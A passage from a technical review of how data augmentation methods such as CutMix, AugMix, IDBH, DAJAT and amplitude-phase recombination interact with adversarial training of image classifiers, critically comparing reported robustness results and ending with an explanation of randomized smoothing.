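CutMix raised the robust accuracy of the WRN-28-10 by 3.06 points, whereas Mixup raised it by only 0.91. Against L2 attacks with a budget of 128/255, CutMix raised the same network's robust accuracy from 72.56% to 76.12%. On CIFAR-100, the WRN-70-16 gained 2.62 points. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the gain was only 0.49 points. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this smaller gain to the several digits that each picture already contains.

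Gradient masking is unlikely to explain these gains. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, found no adversarial examples that the gradient attacks had missed. Accuracy levelled off after about 50 attack steps, and it fell steadily as the perturbation budget grew.

### Why averaging suits CutMix

Rebuffi and colleagues argue that weight averaging works like an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions the user averages. If a network's output were linear in its weights, then averaging two sets of weights would give exactly the average of their outputs:

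f(x; ½θ₁ + ½θ₂) = ½·f(x; θ₁) + ½·f(x; θ₂)

Real networks are not linear in this sense, but two snapshots from the same training run may be close enough for the equation to hold roughly.

An ensemble is most useful when its members are equally good but make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots with about the same robust accuracy from one CutMix run. Out of 10,000 test pictures under attack, each snapshot misclassified an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly. A majority vote would correct all of these mistakes if the attacks stayed the same, but an attacker would target the ensemble itself, so the real gain is smaller.

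They also combined two separately trained CutMix networks and measured 56.35% robust accuracy, 3.82 points better than one network alone. A single CutMix network without averaging must therefore have had about 52.5%, which is lower than the 53.66% they report for crops without averaging. Averaging added about five points with CutMix but only 0.78 with crops, so CutMix's entire advantage in this experiment depended on averaging. This agrees with the early negative results, which found no clear benefit from augmentation and early stopping.

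The best length for the weight average also fits the explanation. With crops alone, robust accuracy was highest at τ = 0.9925, which covers little more than one pass through the training images, and a longer average included too many overfitted weights. With CutMix, a longer average was always better.

Rebuffi and colleagues' explanation for the gap between CutMix and Mixup is less secure. They suggest that augmentation for adversarial training has to preserve fine detail, which Mixup blends at every pixel but CutMix leaves intact inside and outside the patch. Mixup worked best when the blend stayed close to one of the originals, while CutMix worked best with large patches, 20 pixels wide in a picture 32 pixels wide. Among single operations, inverting the colours scored five to seven points below the median operation, and posterising scored up to 4.2 points below it. Yet equalising a picture's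 brightness levels, which also changes every pixel, did slightly better than the median.

If the hypothesis is right, AugMix should work poorly with adversarial training, because it posterises images and blends several distorted copies at every pixel.

### Varied pictures that are not too hard

Li and Spratling wanted to know whether augmentation could help without weight averaging. They suspected that earlier attempts had chosen augmentations of the wrong difficulty, and measured difficulty as

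hardness = robust accuracy on ordinary test pictures / robust accuracy on augmented test pictures

Both accuracies come from a network adversarially trained without augmentation. The network had 46.93% accuracy on ordinary pictures under a 50-step PGD attack. Rotating the pictures by 15 degrees reduced this to about 30%, so rotation at that angle has a hardness of 1.56.

Harder augmentations reduced robust overfitting. Up to a point they also raised robust accuracy, though they usually lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Beyond that point both accuracies fell, because the network lacked the capacity to fit the distorted images. Smaller networks reached that point with milder augmentations. Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image, worked best with a square 8 pixels wide on a very narrow network and 20 pixels wide on the PreAct ResNet-18.

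Making augmentations more varied had fewer drawbacks than making them harder. Li and Spratling kept the hardness roughly constant and increased the number of operations, the range of strengths, or the number of positions where Cutout could place its square. More operations and more positions reduced overfitting and raised both clean and robust accuracy. A wider range of strengths usually raised clean accuracy but improved robust accuracy only for some operations.

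Their own augmentation, IDBH (for "improved diversity and balanced hardness"), flips the picture, crops it and moves the remaining part to a random position. It then changes the colour or shape and may blank out a rectangle. They searched for the settings jointly to keep the combination varied but not too hard. AutoAugment applies operations such as colour changes and rotations, following rules that a search program optimised for clean accuracy. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

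| Augmentation | Peak | End of training | Peak with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 48.21% | 42.46% | 49.18% |
| Cutout | 49.18% | 47.75% | 50.18% |
| CutMix | 49.73% | 48.09% | 50.57% |
| AutoAugment | 49.15% | 48.71% | 49.53% |
| IDBH, strong version | 50.74% | 49.99% | 51.49% |

Li and Spratling say that Cutout and CutMix fail to beat the early-stopped baseline, which is true if the two methods' final accuracy is compared with the baseline's peak. When CutMix training is also stopped early, it beats the baseline by 1.52 points. With weight averaging, its lead is 1.39 points, close to the 1.76 points that Rebuffi and colleagues measured for a ResNet-18. The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

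On the narrow network, CutMix peaked at 45.10% and the baseline at 45.11%, while IDBH reached 46.15%. Small differences call for some caution because Li and Spratling picked the best point in training by its score on the test images, which makes the peaks slightly too high. The baseline's peak also varied across three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.57 points.

Results with AutoAugment show that a weak attack can mislead researchers even when they use adversarial training. Tack and colleagues had reported that AutoAugment eliminated robust overfitting and greatly improved robustness. Li and Spratling reproduced a clear gain under ten-step PGD, but under the stronger AutoAttack, the network's accuracy at the end of training was only half a point above the baseline's peak.

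### When CutMix does harm

Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) obtained a much worse result for CutMix in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one augmentation at a time and tested it at 8/255 with GAMA, a strong gradient attack. Robust accuracy was 50.00% with flips and crops, 50.14% with Cutout, 48.84% with AugMix, 45.07% with Mixup and 41.57% with CutMix. The CutMix network did worse than the one trained without any augmentation, which reached 43.20%.

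Addepalli and colleagues also used weight averaging, so a lack of it can't explain this failure. They traced the failure to the activation function and to weight decay in the batch normalisation layers. CutMix reached 49.18% when they switched to another group's code, which exempts those layers from weight decay and replaces ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth function called Swish. Going back to ReLU lowered the result to 46.60%, and restoring weight decay in the batch normalisation layers lowered it to 36.36%.

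The experiment shows how to avoid the harm, but it doesn't show that CutMix helps a small network, because it includes no network trained with crops alone under the same settings.

The length of training also matters. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 for 400 passes through the data, CutMix raised its accuracy under attack by 2.96 points. They also gave Addepalli and colleagues results for the same type of network after 110 passes, where CutMix raised accuracy under 40-step PGD by only 0.68 points, from 56.92% to 57.60%. The two gains are not exactly comparable because the attacks differ, but a network probably needs more time to learn from mixed images.

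The strength of the mixing may explain another disagreement. Robust accuracy fell from a peak of 50.57% to 47.50% in the averaged CutMix network that Li and Spratling trained, but kept rising in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments. Rebuffi and colleagues drew the patch area from a uniform distribution, while Li and Spratling used a Beta distribution with α = 0.25, which they found worked best for their smaller network. Before any trimming at the edges, one of the two pictures supplies more than nine tenths of the area in about 62% of mixes under the Beta distribution, compared with 20% under the uniform distribution. Most of Li and Spratling's training pictures were therefore almost unmixed, which leaves more room for overfitting.

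CutMix thus helps most with a large network, long training, a smooth activation function and weight averaging. Small networks gain less and may lose clean accuracy, which fell by 2.55 points for the ResNet-18.

### Separate statistics for plain and augmented pictures

Addepalli and colleagues explain the failures by noting that augmentation adds variety but also makes the training pictures differ from the unaugmented test pictures. They argue that this difference matters more under attack because an attacker works on pixel values, which augmentation changes a great deal even when the object is still obvious.

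Their method, DAJAT, trains on both kinds of picture at once. Each picture goes through the network once after flips and crops, and usually twice more after AutoAugment, with a separate attack on each version. The versions share most of the network's weights but have their own batch normalisation:

ĝ = γ·(g − μ)/σ + β

Here g is a unit's output, μ and σ are its recent average and spread, and γ and β are learned numbers (this β is unrelated to the one in TRADES). Much as Vaish and colleagues did for pictures with added waves, DAJAT keeps one set of all four for plain pictures and another for augmented ones, and uses only the plain set after training. It also uses AugMix's consistency loss.

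After 200 epochs, a WRN-34-10 trained with DAJAT reached 88.71% clean accuracy and 57.81% under AutoAttack, compared with 85.36% and 56.17% for a strong version of TRADES without the extra augmentation. DAJAT needs separate batch-normalisation statistics for plain and augmented images. When Addepalli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a single set for plain images and three AutoAugment versions, robust accuracy fell from 51.81% to 43.57%. It fell to 4.20% when they also removed the consistency loss.

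Separate statistics also improved CutMix's robust accuracy on the original ResNet-18, from 41.57% to 50.90%. In the version with Swish and no weight decay on batch normalisation, DAJAT with two CutMix copies reached 52.22%, compared with 49.24% for CutMix alone.

These results are evidence that augmentations can be useful without preserving fine detail. AutoAugment changes colours and contrast heavily, yet it helps when unaugmented images have their own statistics. The difficulty may come from using the same statistics for augmented and unaugmented images, which differ greatly.

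### AugMix alongside adversarial examples

AugMix fits easily into adversarial training, because its consistency loss already compares three versions of each picture. The trainer can replace one of the two distorted copies with an adversarial example:

L(f(x), y) + λ·JS[ f(x), f(x_aug), f(x + δ) ]

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, x_aug is the AugMix version, and λ is a fixed weight. This method is called RobustAugMix. According to Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, it keeps clean accuracy high but loses some robust accuracy. One likely reason is that the main loss depends only on the clean image, so training never directly requires the network to label the attacked image correctly.

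Their own method, RTDA, changes the first term to L(f(x + δ), y) and leaves the rest unchanged. They tested it on 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 frames from ultrasound videos, and compared it with six other training methods. They report that RTDA was more robust to attack on all three sets and less affected by changes in contrast, while clean accuracy stayed high.

The attacks were milder than those in the CIFAR-10 experiments. For the X-rays and ultrasound frames, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues set the training budget near the point where an ordinary network begins to fail, whereas an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has no accuracy left at 8/255. They tested with 20-step PGD rather than AutoAttack. RTDA differs from RobustAugMix only in its first term, so an advantage over RobustAugMix would be evidence for training directly on adversarial examples, not for AugMix.

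Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *AugRmixAT*, combined AugMix, CutMix and adversarial examples in one method. The program takes a picture, an AugMix version of it and a PGD adversarial example. It then mixes each of the three with the matching version of a second picture, using Mixup, CutMix or one of two related methods chosen at random. With primes for the mixed pictures, the loss is

L(f(x′), y′) + λ₁·JS[ f(x′), f(x′_aug) ] + λ₂·JS[ f(x′), f(x′_adv) ]

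The weight λ₁ controls how strongly the predictions must agree on the AugMix version, and λ₂ does the same for the attacked version. The table gives accuracy for a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix alone | 96.49% | 53.38% | 0.23% |
| Adversarial training | 87.06% | 59.04% | 51.11% |
| AugRmixAT, λ₂ = 1 | 98.17% | 88.01% | 53.21% |
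| AugRmixAT, λ₂ = 32 | 89.14% | 65.88% | 57.50% |

With λ₂ = 32, AugRmixAT beat adversarial training by 6.39 points under PGD and had higher clean accuracy. With λ₂ = 1, it had by far the best clean accuracy and still did slightly better than adversarial training under PGD. It also had the lowest average error on corrupted images, 7.56%, compared with 8.33% for AugMix.

Several details make these robustness gains less certain. Liu and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, and the 35-point gap between FGSM and PGD for the version with λ₂ = 1 suggests that its gradients are unreliable for large steps. Their ten-step PGD changed each pixel value by 0.003 per step, so it could not reach the perturbation limit even if every step went in the same direction. The adversarially trained network was more accurate under this attack than under FGSM. Increasing the number of steps from ten to 20 cut the accuracy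 of the λ₂ = 1 version from 66.22% to 53.21%, and more steps might have lowered it further.

The comparison network also seems weak. Li and Spratling's early-stopped WRN-34-10 kept 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is more than Liu and colleagues' network kept under PGD, a weaker attack. Robust overfitting may have lowered the baseline's accuracy, in which case part of the 6.39-point gain comes from avoiding that overfitting.

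Liu and colleagues did not test their method without AugMix, but they varied λ₁, the weight on consistency under AugMix, using a PreAct ResNet-18. Raising λ₁ from 1 to 5 improved accuracy on corrupted pictures from 89.28% to 91.05% but lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.23% to 39.00%. Raising λ₂ from 1 to 32 had the opposite effect, increasing PGD accuracy to 54.86% and reducing accuracy on corrupted pictures to 76.41%.

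On harder datasets, the version with λ₂ = 1, which Liu and colleagues recommend for practical use, did worse than plain adversarial training. Under a second PGD attack with a different loss, this version's accuracy was 22.15% on CIFAR-100, compared with 25.43% for adversarial training, and 3.48% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 12.55%.

Addepalli and colleagues' experiments don't show a clear benefit from AugMix either. AugMix alone lowered robust accuracy from 50.00% to 48.84%, while adding it to plain pictures with separate statistics gave 50.40%. Adding a second copy with only flips and crops instead gave 51.30% in one comparison and 49.88% in another, so it is unclear whether AugMix did more than showing the network each picture twice.

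*AugMax* (2021) extends AugMix by searching for the combinations of random operations that are hardest for the network. Like an attack, this is a search for the worst case, but it is limited to operations such as rotating and shearing. The goal is to produce pictures that are as varied and as hard as possible. Li and Spratling also favour variety, but their results suggest that pictures shouldn't be made as hard as possible in adversarial training, where the network already has difficulty fitting the attacked pictures.

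### Computing the perturbations in advance

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into attacking every picture again as the network changes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, tried to avoid this by training a second network, the generator, to produce perturbations before the main training begins. The generator takes a picture and returns a change of at most 0.03 per pixel value. It is trained to raise the loss of a classifier whose weights are drawn at random at the start of each pass and then held fixed, so it can't specialise in the weaknesses of one network.

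The program then freezes the generator and adds its perturbations to the training images, as with any other augmentation. The perturbations don't adapt to the network being trained, so this isn't adversarial training in the usual sense.

A WRN-34-10 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reportedly had 92.29% clean accuracy and 48.83% accuracy under PGD, compared with 4.89% under PGD for CutMix and 4.75% for AugMix. If its accuracy were as high under AutoAttack, the method would nearly match the robust accuracy of some adversarially trained networks, with much higher clean accuracy and much less computation.

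The CIFAR-100 results give good reason for doubt, because every network kept more accuracy under PGD than under FGSM. The network trained with the generator kept 30.46% under PGD and 19.50% under FGSM, and the ordinary network kept 5.98% and 2.81%. PGD should normally do more damage than the single-step FGSM at the same budget, so either the budgets differed or the PGD attack was not working properly. The comparison does not include AutoAttack.

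Wang and colleagues also tested soft labels, which give most of the probability to the correct class and divide the rest among the others. Adding soft labels to AugMix raised accuracy from 3.75% to 44.15%, and adding them to ordinary training raised it from 4.60% to 16.67%. Wang and colleagues conclude that soft labels explain much of the robustness that other researchers credited to Mixup and similar methods.

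However, the accuracies before the change match the FGSM results in their main comparison, so the gains were probably measured under FGSM. Soft labels change the shape of the loss without showing the network any new images, so the gains may come from gradient masking, as CutMix's advantage under FGSM probably did. The result still supports one of their criticisms, that comparing two augmentations is unfair if only one of them softens the labels.

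### How much of the best results comes from augmentation

CutMix is one of several ways to improve adversarial training, and it helps less when the others are already in use. The most useful breakdown of the gains dates from 2021, so it shows their relative size, not the current RobustBench record. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) combined CutMix with images from a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Their other paper from that year reports results with 500,000 external images. The table gives the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

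| Training pictures | Without CutMix | With CutMix | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 57.14% | 60.07% | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 and generated pictures | 63.58% | 64.20% | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10 and outside pictures | 65.88% | 66.56% | 0.68 |

Generated images added 6.44 points of robust accuracy and outside images added 8.74, two to three times as much as CutMix. When either was used, CutMix added less than one point. With outside images on the smaller WRN-28-10, CutMix lowered robust accuracy from 63.05% to 62.06%. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity to learn from so much extra data.

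The difference seems to come from how much new information the pictures contain. CutMix, Cutout and Mixup rearrange existing training pictures, and the results stay close to the originals. Rebuffi and colleagues checked this by using a network's measure of visual similarity to find each new picture's nearest neighbour in the training and test sets. The augmented pictures were mostly closest to training pictures, while the nearest neighbours of outside pictures were well spread between the two sets.

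Using a larger network raised robust accuracy about as much as CutMix did. Moving from the WRN-28-10 to the WRN-70-16 added 2.73 points with crops and 2.57 with CutMix, but the larger network has more than seven times as many weights. CutMix adds none, though it needs long training.

Li and Spratling found a similar result on the WRN-34-10 with IDBH, a more carefully designed augmentation. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack, and IDBH raised this to 55.83%. Adding weight averaging and a method that makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its weights raised it to 58.16%. Earlier methods had reached 59.53% with 500,000 extra unlabelled images and 60.60% with ten million generated ones. IDBH closed more than half of the gap to these methods only when combined with the other two techniques.

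## Fourier augmentation combined with adversarial training or randomized smoothing

Frequency augmentation used alone fails against strong attacks, much as CutMix does. In *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers*, Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2022) trained three types of network on CIFAR-10 with Amplitude-Phase Recombination (APR), which replaces an image's amplitudes with those of another image but keeps its phases and label. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, two of the networks had 0.3% accuracy and the third had 0%. At an L2 budget of 0.5, their accuracy was between 1.5% and 7.7%, a few points higher than that of networks with ordinary training. Any protection against strong attacks therefore depends on the method combined with the augmentation. Most researchers have used adversarial training, while others have used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of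 an image and returns the most common prediction.

### AutoAttack tests of APR and HybridAugment++

Chen and colleagues, who proposed APR, ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. All five were adversarially trained with Wong and colleagues' version of FGSM, which starts from a random point inside the perturbation budget. The random start makes FGSM training much more useful against PGD, and using a single attack step per picture keeps the compute low. APR is applied to the clean pictures before they are attacked.

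| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM adversarial training | 83.3% | 43.2% |
| The same with Cutout | 81.3% | 41.6% |
| The same with APR-P (amplitudes from another picture) | 85.3% | 44.1% |
| The same with APR-S (amplitudes from an altered copy) | 83.5% | 45.0% |
| The same with both forms of APR | 84.3% | 45.7% |

The two forms of APR together added 2.5 points. Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of the remaining 43.2%, since a network trained with APR alone has almost no accuracy at this budget. The 0.9-point gain from APR-P is too small to trust, because with 10,000 test pictures each figure has a sampling error of about 0.5 points, and Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs. The gain from both forms is more reliable, but the network is still less accurate than one trained with PGD and no APR, for which Li later measured 47.63% under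 AutoAttack using the same type of network.

Yucel and colleagues write that HybridAugment, which swaps fine detail between pictures, "induces adversarial robustness", but the networks they tested with AutoAttack also had FGSM adversarial training, to make the comparison with APR fair. They report clear improvements over strong baselines, and further gains from HybridAugment++, when the augmentation is added to adversarial training. The networks with very low error on corrupted pictures were trained separately, without adversarial examples, so the results don't show that a single network can handle both corruption and attacks well.

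### Exchanging amplitudes with an adversarial example

APR takes its new amplitudes from a picture chosen without regard to the network's weaknesses. Tan and colleagues take them from an adversarial version of the same picture. The trainer attacks a clean picture x to get x_adv and builds two new pictures:

x_AA = IDFT( A(x_adv) ⊗ e^(i·P(x)) )

x_AP = IDFT( A(x) ⊗ e^(i·P(x_adv)) )

The adversarial amplitude picture, x_AA, combines attacked amplitudes with clean phases, and the adversarial phase picture, x_AP, combines clean amplitudes with attacked phases. The inverse discrete Fourier transform (IDFT) turns each combination back into a picture. Training repeats the attack as the network changes, so the amplitudes in x_AA keep changing while the phases stay fixed. Tan and colleagues expected this to teach the network to recognise objects from phase and to resist changes in amplitude.

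The exchange weakens the attack. Each wave is represented by a complex number, and changing only that number's size never moves it farther than making the same change in size and also changing its angle. The L2 distance from the clean picture to x_AA is therefore never greater than the distance to x_adv.

The table shows results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Every network also trained on clean images, and the last column gives accuracy on images with the most severe common corruptions.

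| Added training pictures | Clean | PGD at 8/255 | PGD at L2 0.5 | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 80.9% |
| FGSM examples | 93.3% | 3.4% | 7.9% | 83.7% |
| Amplitude pictures made with FGSM | 92.8% | 30.6% | 54.3% | 84.9% |
| PGD examples | 85.0% | 53.9% | 57.4% | 79.1% |
| Amplitude pictures made with PGD | 90.1% | 47.9% | 60.2% | 83.1% |

With FGSM training, the exchange raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 by 27 points, mostly because ordinary FGSM training had failed. The network trained on FGSM examples classified 87.4% of them correctly at 8/255 but only 3.4% of PGD examples. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting, and Mądry and colleagues had seen it before. The exchange prevented it. On two other types of network, ordinary FGSM training did not fail this way, and the exchange lowered accuracy under PGD from 45.7% to 28.7% and from 31.6%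 to 22.1%.

Adding the amplitude exchange to PGD training lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy under attack at 8/255 by six points, but raised accuracy by five points on clean images and four on corrupted ones. Adversarial training with a smaller perturbation budget would probably produce a similar trade-off. Tan and colleagues did not test this, so their results don't show that amplitude has a special role in the improvement.

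Tan and colleagues tested with FGSM and PGD but not AutoAttack. They give the PGD step size as 0.1, which is more than three times the budget of 8/255. If the steps were that large, the projection would put almost every pixel value back at an edge of the budget after each step, and the attack could miss adversarial examples between the edges. FGSM also overstated robustness in one experiment, in which the training attack could change each pixel value by half its range. A network trained on amplitude pictures from this attack kept 71.1% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 but only 2.1% under PGD.

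They also repeated the combination of APR and FGSM adversarial training, with a WideResNet and no clean pictures in the training data. APR raised accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 19.1% to 36.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.7% to 16.8% on CIFAR-100. This independent test supports Chen and colleagues' finding that APR helps, but not their estimate of how much, because the networks without APR had again overfitted to FGSM. Training on adversarial amplitude pictures did better than APR on CIFAR-10 (40.4%) but worse on CIFAR-100 (14.3%).

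### Do attacks work through amplitude or phase?

Chen and colleagues designed APR because they believed that depending too much on amplitude makes networks fragile. Li observed instead that attacks damage the phase more than the amplitude. Yet both recommend nearly the same augmentation, which varies the amplitudes and keeps the phases.

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues divided the amplitudes of clean and adversarial images from one category into low, middle and high bands and plotted each band in two dimensions. The two groups formed different patterns in the middle and high bands but were indistinguishable in the low band. The researchers took this as further evidence that amplitude is the weak point.

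Li measured how attacked amplitudes and attacked phases affect the predicted label. Li made adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 test pictures using PGD, FAB, Square Attack and C&W, which directly reduces the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one. Li then split each example into an amplitude picture and a phase picture, as Tan and colleagues had done. An ordinary ResNet-18 classified none of the full adversarial examples correctly. It did better on pictures with attacked amplitudes than on those with attacked phases.

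Tan and colleagues found the same order. Their ordinary ResNet-18 misclassified 5.2% of clean pictures, 99.9% of PGD examples, 37.8% of the amplitude pictures and 76.4% of the phase pictures. Two other types of network gave similar results. The attacked phases clearly do more damage in an ordinary network, though the attacked amplitudes also do substantial damage.

The plots don't contradict this, because they show how amplitudes change, not which changes cause errors. An attacker can use a perturbation of the same size to change either the amplitude or, almost exclusively, the phase. For example, if a wave has the Fourier coefficient 10, adding 1 makes it 11 and changes only the amplitude. Adding i makes it 10 + i, which raises the amplitude only to 10.05 but turns the phase by 5.7 degrees.

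At high frequencies, the wave is often weaker than the perturbation. Suppose its coefficient is 0.5. Adding a number of size 1 in any direction gives an amplitude between 0.5 and 1.5, so the amplitude cannot fall. The phase can turn by as much as half a circle. A perturbation will therefore tend to strengthen the weak waves in every picture, which would separate clean and attacked pictures on a map of amplitudes. It will also scramble the phases of those waves, but Chen and colleagues plotted only amplitudes.

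Their other evidence was a photograph of a revolver that a network labelled a jigsaw puzzle after they replaced every amplitude in it. An attacker limited to 8/255 can't make a change that large. Both findings can hold, because a network can be heavily influenced by large amplitude changes and still be easier to fool through phase when the change has to be small.

The split pictures are also limited because the attack optimised amplitude and phase together, and the two were separated afterwards. An attacker who could change only amplitudes would choose different changes and might raise the error rate far above 37.8%.

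Adversarial training also changes whether phase or amplitude is more vulnerable. Li's adversarially trained network was less accurate on pictures with attacked amplitudes than on those with attacked phases, the reverse of the ordinary network. This result is closer to Chen and colleagues' view. When Li added random amplitude mixing to the adversarial training, accuracy rose on full adversarial examples and on pictures with attacked phases, but hardly changed on pictures with attacked amplitudes. The mixing seems to have improved the network's use of phase but not its resistance to attacked amplitudes.

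### How DAT trains a network

Li argues that random amplitudes are a poor choice for training. Amplitudes from a very different picture can make the object hard to recognise, while those from a similar picture let the network keep using amplitude. Li's method, Dual Adversarial Training (DAT), therefore trains a second network, the generator, to choose the amplitudes.

The generator is a small network of four layers. It receives 100 random numbers and the classifier's current scores for a picture, and returns an amplitude for each wave, A_G. The program draws λ uniformly between 0 and 1 and mixes these amplitudes with the picture's own:

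A_mix = λ·A_G + (1 − λ)·A(x)

If a wave has an amplitude of 6, the generator outputs 2 and λ is 0.25, the new amplitude is 5. Combining A_mix with the original phases gives a new picture, x̂, which keeps the original label.

Next, the program attacks both x and x̂. It uses PGD at 8/255, but with a loss that has an extra term:

L(f(x′), y) + β·KL[ f(x′) ‖ f(x) ]

Here x′ is the picture under attack. The first term increases as the correct label becomes less likely, and the second increases as the predicted probabilities move away from those for the unattacked picture. Li added the second term so that the attack would progress faster, and cut the usual ten steps to five. Five steps of 2/255 are enough to reach the edge of the perturbation budget. Attacking two pictures for five steps each takes about as much computation as attacking one for ten.

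The program then computes a training loss for each picture, L_AT, which is much like the TRADES loss and uses the same weight β as the attack. It combines the two losses:

L_DAT = ½·( L_AT(x) + L_AT(x̂) ) + ω·JS[ f(x), f(x̂) ]

Li set β to 15 and ω to 2. The last term, the divergence that AugMix uses, keeps the predictions for the original and recombined pictures close together. Training updates the classifier's weights to lower L_DAT and the generator's to raise it. The generator thus learns to produce amplitudes that make the pictures harder to classify, while the mixing step keeps part of the original amplitudes. As in DAJAT, the two kinds of picture have separate batch normalisation. The trained classifier runs without the generator, so an attacker faces an ordinary network.

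Li also gives a mathematical argument that DAT makes the classifier ignore amplitude. If h_i is one of the features on which the last layer bases its decision, and w_ji is the weight that connects it to class j, then to second order the augmentation adds a penalty bounded by a multiple of

Σᵢ Var(h_i)·Σⱼ w_ji²

Training penalizes features that vary greatly between versions of a picture, so it should shrink their weights. Li concludes that the weights on amplitude features go to zero. This is too strong, because a penalty on a useful feature normally reduces its weight without making it zero. The proof also assumes that amplitude features vary more than phase features across all the versions in training. This may not hold, because those versions include adversarial examples, which Li says severely damage the phase.

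### What DAT gains, and under which attacks

Li trained ResNet-18 networks on three datasets, attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255 and averaged seven runs. The reported gains over the best earlier methods are about 2.1 points on CIFAR-10, 2.2 on CIFAR-100 and 2.3 on Tiny ImageNet. Each gain is an average over FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, C&W and AutoAttack. The gains under AutoAttack alone are roughly half as large.

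| Dataset | Best earlier method, AutoAttack | DAT, AutoAttack | Gain under AutoAttack | Gain under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.51% | 51.36% | 0.85 | 3.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.82% | 27.11% | 1.29 | 2.54 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16.31% | 17.51% | 1.20 | 2.83 |

The AutoAttack gains are still several times the variation between runs, which was under 0.2 points for DAT. But PGD overstates DAT's robustness. On CIFAR-10, switching from 20-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 3.7 points for ordinary adversarial training and 6.2 points for DAT. The improvement in clean accuracy is easier to trust because it doesn't depend on an attack. On CIFAR-100, DAT reached 62.57% clean accuracy, compared with 58.44% for the best earlier method.

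The generator seems to matter more than amplitude mixing itself. Li trained a version that took its amplitudes from random training images, as APR-P does, but was otherwise unchanged. On CIFAR-10, it had 49.81% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.52% for the same adversarial training without recombined images. This 0.29-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Random amplitudes appeared to add 2.56 points under 20-step PGD, but most of that gain disappears under AutoAttack, so testing only with PGD would have overstated their benefit. The small effect is consistent with the 0.9 points that Chen and colleagues measured for APR-P.

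The full method reached 51.36% accuracy under AutoAttack. Replacing the amplitudes completely, without mixing in the originals, lowered this to 50.13%. Using one set of batch normalisation statistics for both original and recombined pictures lowered it to 46.53%, worse than using no recombined pictures.

Li also replaced the recombined pictures with more familiar augmentations. Accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 50.28% with Cutout, 50.13% with CutMix and 50.42% with AutoAugment, each about one point below DAT. This is the most direct evidence that altering frequencies can improve adversarial training more than rearranging pixels does. The comparison may be unfair to CutMix, however, because its advantage in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments came from weight averaging.

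DAT's lead nearly disappears when its competitors also use weight averaging and a method that makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its weights. With both techniques, a WRN-34-10 trained with DAT reached 58.12% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Li measured 57.64% for IDBH, Li and Spratling's augmentation, with the same techniques, but Li and Spratling reported 58.16%, slightly above DAT.

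Here too, new images improve robust accuracy more than new amplitudes do. Li trained a WRN-28-10 using DAT and images from a diffusion model. Increasing the number of these images from one million to 20 million raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 64.25% to 68.18%. The best earlier method reached 67.75% with 20 million images, 0.43 points below DAT in a comparison of single runs.

One pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 218 seconds with DAT and 187 with either PGD training or TRADES, a modest increase of about 17%. Li notes that robust overfitting still limits how long DAT can train unless it is combined with methods such as the weight-sensitivity one, and that DAT needs further work to handle common corruptions. The second limitation is surprising because DAT grew out of APR, which Chen and colleagues had used mainly against corruptions.

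### Randomized smoothing and FourierMix

AutoAttack can show only that four particular attacks fail. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter standardized in 2019, gives a guarantee against every attack within a certain L2 distance. It turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. To label an image x, g adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the result, and repeats this many times. It then returns the label that f produced most often.

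Suppose f returns that label for a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then no change shorter than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter g's answer. R is the certified radius. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of normally distributed values lies.

The formula comes from considering the worst possible f. Moving the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The share p falls fastest if f's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ, and in that case the share after the move is

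Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This share reaches one half exactly when ‖δ‖ = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). For any other f, the share falls more slowly, so the label stays the same at least up to that distance.

With σ = 0.25, a picture that f classifies as a frog in 90% of noisy copies has a certified radius of 0.32. At 99% the radius is 0.58, and a radius of 0.5, the usual L2 budget, requires 97.7%. The program can only estimate p from a sample, often of many thousands of copies, so labelling a picture takes much more computation. It uses a cautious lower estimate of p, and the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. The guarantee is weak against L-infinity attacks. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a radius of 0.5 covers all L-infinity changes only up to about 2.3/255.

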